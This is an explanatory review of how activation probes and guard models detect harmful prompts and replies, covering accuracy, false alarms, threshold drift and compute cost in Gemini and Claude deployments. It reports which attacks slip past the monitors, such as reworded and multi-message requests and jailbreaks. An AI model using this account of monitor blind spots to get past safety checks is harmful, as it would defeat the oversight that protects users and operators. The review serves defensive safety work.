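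Other detectors follow the model's activity beyond the prompt. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks hidden states while the model writes its reply. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent probe that carries a small memory from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation. The researchers divided records of AI agents' work into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled most of the chunks as harmful or harmless. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks at a setting that flagged 5.4% of harmless records.

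The recurrent probe was about as good as the best alternatives at deciding whether a record contained any harm, and its main advantage was in locating the harm. Training with a separate label for each chunk helped it locate harm, while a single label for the whole record worked better for classifying complete records. Alfano and colleagues conclude that a probe can detect harm in a record without reliably locating it.

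## Accuracy, false alarms and cost in use

Comparisons between probes and guard models often use scores from different papers or detectors trained on different data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested both on the same conversations with Qwen2.5 32B, a chat model from Alibaba. The guard models were more accurate, but the probes needed far less computation.

### Four probes and two guard models

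Guan and colleagues trained four probes on hidden states from layer 48, using 20,000 prompts with replies, half of them unsafe. One probe averages the tokens, one uses only the last token, one takes the highest average in any 16-token window, and one takes an attention-weighted average. The two guard models were a 7B version of Qwen2.5, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same examples, and Qwen3Guard 4B, which they used as released.

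The test data were 918 exchanges in which Qwen2.5 32B answered prompts that used one of two well-known jailbreaks. It gave 384 harmful replies and 534 safe ones. The researchers used 89 exchanges to set each detector's threshold, aiming for 1% false alarms, and tested on the other 829:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful exchanges detected | Safe exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
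| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Probe, highest window | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Probe, attention-weighted | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The window probe and the fine-tuned guard model have similar AUROCs, but the probe raised many more false alarms. When both detected the same share of harmful exchanges, the probe flagged 33 of the 483 safe exchanges and the guard model flagged one.

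Only one detector kept its false alarms below 1%, partly because the calibration set contained just 51 safe exchanges. Each is about 2% of the set, so no threshold can flag exactly 1% of them. A threshold that flags none of the 51 will flag, on average, one in 52 new exchanges of the same kind, or 1.9%. If the exchanges are independent, chance alone would push that rate above 3.9% about one time in eight, but above 6.8% only about 3% of the time. The small calibration set could therefore explain most of the excess, though less easily for the window probe.

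Guan and colleagues also measured how early each detector raised an alarm, checking the reply every 32 characters as the model wrote it. Qwen3Guard detected 94.8% of harmful replies, and its median first alarm came 3.4% of the way through the reply. The window probe detected 91.3%, with a median of 14.3%. In a 2,000-character reply, that is about 70 characters in for Qwen3Guard and 290 for the window probe. The window probe flagged 1.7% of safe replies and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.8%, a difference of only about seven replies. The fine-tuned guard model, which was nearly perfect on complete exchanges, detected 57.5% of harmful replies in this test and flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

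### The cost of one check

A guard model processes the whole text, which takes about 2 × P × L operations for P parameters and L tokens. The window probe only multiplies each existing hidden state by a set of weights, which takes about 2 × H × L operations for hidden states of length H. For a typical exchange of just over 400 tokens, Guan and colleagues estimate 3.4 trillion operations for Qwen3Guard and 4.5 million for the window probe, a ratio of about 750,000 to one.

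By the same formula, Qwen2.5 32B needs about 28 trillion operations to process the exchange. Qwen3Guard adds roughly 12% to that, the fine-tuned 7B model 25%, and the probe less than a millionth.

As with SIREN, this advantage depends on running the probe on the model that answers the user. When Guan and colleagues tested replies from smaller models, they had to run each exchange through Qwen2.5 32B to get activations, which takes about eight times as much compute as running Qwen3Guard. Accuracy also fell. On exchanges from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.844 and the window probe 0.962, compared with 0.978 for Qwen3Guard.

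### From whole exchanges to prompts alone

In the main test, whether an exchange counted as harmful depended on the model's reply, but a detector that sees only the prompt must give the same score whether the model complies or refuses. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues used 1,250 replies from a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B. Guard models that read only the prompt were near chance at predicting which replies would be harmful, with AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.513. They could score this low even if they recognised harmful requests, because the model answered some requests safely on one attempt and harmfully on another.

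The AUROCs and alarm times for Qwen2.5 32B are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would screen prompts. The compute comparison still applies, because a probe can reuse the activations from reading a prompt in the same way. Setting a strict threshold with few harmless examples is also difficult when screening prompts.

The false-alarm rates were also measured on an unusual population, safe replies to jailbreaks. Many of these are presumably refusals, and blocking a refusal does little damage. Guan and colleagues also used the window probe to block replies from a 14B model that fine-tuning on harmless data had made less safe. The average success rate of the two jailbreaks fell from 50% to 4.2%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%, or four more prompts out of 250.

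In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks to detect unsafe prompts from the last token's hidden state in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each check took less than a millisecond, while generating a reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The F1 scores were 99.1% on the plainly worded part of WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, where WildGuard's published score is 81.9%.

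These scores come from held-out parts of the training collections, which is an easier test than using a dataset left out of training entirely. An F1 score of 83.5% can also come with many false alarms. On AEGIS 2.0, the detector caught 81.4% of harmful prompts, and 85.8% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. If half of the test prompts were harmful, it flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, which is far too many for a detector that blocks requests by itself.

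### Why thresholds drift

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the researchers measured how much a threshold's false-alarm rate changes from one kind of harmless prompt to another. They set two linear probes on Vicuna 7B to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, then used the same thresholds on other prompts:

| Prompts | Blocked by the middle-layer probe | Blocked by the early-layer probe |
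|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless prompts from JailbreakBench | 26% | 7% |
| Harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts from JailbreakBench | 89% | 21% |

The middle-layer probe still ranked JailbreakBench's prompts fairly well, but the benchmark's harmless prompts scored higher than general instructions did because they were on the same topics as the harmful ones.

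A made-up example shows how sensitive a strict threshold is to such a shift. Suppose the scores of ordinary instructions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If another set of harmless prompts has the same spread but a mean of 0.5, the threshold flags 3.4% of them. It flags 9% if the mean is 1, and 26% if the mean is 1.7.

Raising the threshold would remove the extra false alarms, but the detector would miss more harmful prompts. Suppose harmful prompts have a mean score of 4 and the same spread. The original threshold catches 95% of them. Flagging only 1% of the harmless prompts with a mean of 1.7 would require a threshold of about 4, which would catch only half of the harmful prompts.

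Subject matter is one cause of these shifts. The early-layer probe largely detected topic, and it separated two harmless collections better than it detected harm. The middle-layer probe also separated these collections, with an AUROC of 0.792, so its scores partly reflect topic. An operator therefore needs to set the threshold on the service's own traffic and recheck it when the traffic changes. Deliberate attacks can also defeat such probes.

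### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The research behind this deployment, by Kramár and colleagues, scored prompts alone. For most of their experiments, they selected the 10-token window probe, which had coped well with very long prompts. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify each prompt:

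| Prompts | Error measured | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests with very long context | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests with very long context | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
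| Harmful requests spread over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful requests reworded by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector was better on every kind of prompt. The probe raised fewer false alarms than Flash on security questions, where the difference between attack and defence can be subtle, but it missed about twice as many of the multi-message and reworded attacks. On ordinary short requests, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 per million (0.7%), compared with 3,000 for Flash. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks.

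These rates come from test sets, not live traffic, but the tests included the kind of traffic change that makes thresholds drift. The researchers set the thresholds on ordinary requests unrelated to coding, then tested them on coding requests.

Training an attention-weighted probe directly on very long prompts also reduced the share of long attacks it missed, from 88% to 1.3%. However, training cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory.

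Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The best design flagged only 0.1% of ordinary short coding requests. It missed 28% of reworded attacks, fewer than the window probe, but it missed more attacks spread over several messages (32%) and more known jailbreaks (11%). Its overall error was statistically indistinguishable from the window probe's.

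The two kinds of detector can be combined so that the probe blocks prompts with very high scores, passes those with very low scores, and leaves the rest to Flash. When Flash handled 8% of the test prompts, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, on a measure that weights the types of error differently. The advantage is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers used the test results to find the best share of prompts to send to Flash.

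### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic also combines a probe with a larger classifier, to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores the whole exchange as it unfolds. If the score passes a threshold, a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also evaluates the exchange. The final score is a weighted sum:

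final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard model score

Anthropic ran the system on production traffic for a month from December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so mistaken refusals made up at most that share.

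Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals from the first system's 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows a smaller drop, because its version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two newer designs without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Compared with those two, the main benefit of adding the probe was that the system needed less computation. The final system also resisted attack better in testing, and testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours.

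The probe's errors help explain why Anthropic kept the guard model. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of real chats from a public collection, the probe was almost as good as the Haiku-based guard model at stopping known jailbreaks. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did.

Anthropic has since used the same arrangement against cyberattacks. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the system card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) describes safeguards that first screen the model's activations and then send flagged traffic to a classifier for the final decision. The definition of misuse can also change between releases. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges but allow some searching for software vulnerabilities, so a detector for the new model needs a different boundary between allowed and blocked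 exchanges.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tried reusing a model's computation both with linear probes and by retraining part of the model as a classifier. The best method added only one layer's worth of computation and detected slightly more than a separate classifier that added about 25%.

### How much two-stage screening saves

If the first detector costs c per exchange, the guard model costs C, and the first detector passes on a share e of all exchanges, the average cost is

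average cost = c + e × C

Before using a probe, Anthropic tried a small guard model as the first stage. It cost about a third as much as the main one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. With C set to 1, the three options are:

| Screening method | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main guard model on everything | – | 1 | 1 |
| Small guard model first | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.433 |
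| Probe first | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Putting the probe first reduces computation about 18-fold compared with running the main guard model on everything, and about eightfold compared with using the small guard model first. The eightfold figure matches the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The paper also reports a 40-fold reduction compared with an earlier guard model that ran on every exchange, but part of that comes from a main guard model that needs less computation. The final system uses 3.5% of the computation of the older design, which had added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Multiplying the two gives an added 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1%.

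When a probe screens exchanges before a guard model, nearly all the remaining compute goes to the exchanges the probe passes on. Halving the share it passes on would halve the total, while a probe that used ten times as much compute would barely raise it. A developer can therefore use a more complicated probe, such as one that reads every layer, if it sends fewer harmless exchanges to the guard model.

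Two stages can also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a probe sends 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones to a guard model, which flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. If the guard model's accuracy doesn't depend on the probe's score, the system catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. With one harmful exchange in a thousand, 64% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 7% for the single detector in the earlier base-rate example.

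The false-alarm rate would be higher if the same harmless exchanges tended to confuse both detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some reason to expect less of this overlap with a probe, because the probe's scores correlated less with the main guard model's scores than the small guard model's scores did.

The benefit depends on blocking a prompt only when the second detector agrees. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* instead tested a system in which any one of seven safeguards could block a prompt. The share of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts that went unanswered was 8% to 39% with a single safeguard in place and 83% with all seven.

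Drift does less damage in a two-stage system. If a change in traffic made the probe send 26% of harmless exchanges to the guard model instead of 5%, the guard model would use about five times as much compute, but it could still clear most of them. It cannot catch attacks that the probe misses, because it receives only the exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, as the window probe did in the Gemini tests, the system would catch at most 74% of them, even with a perfect guard model.
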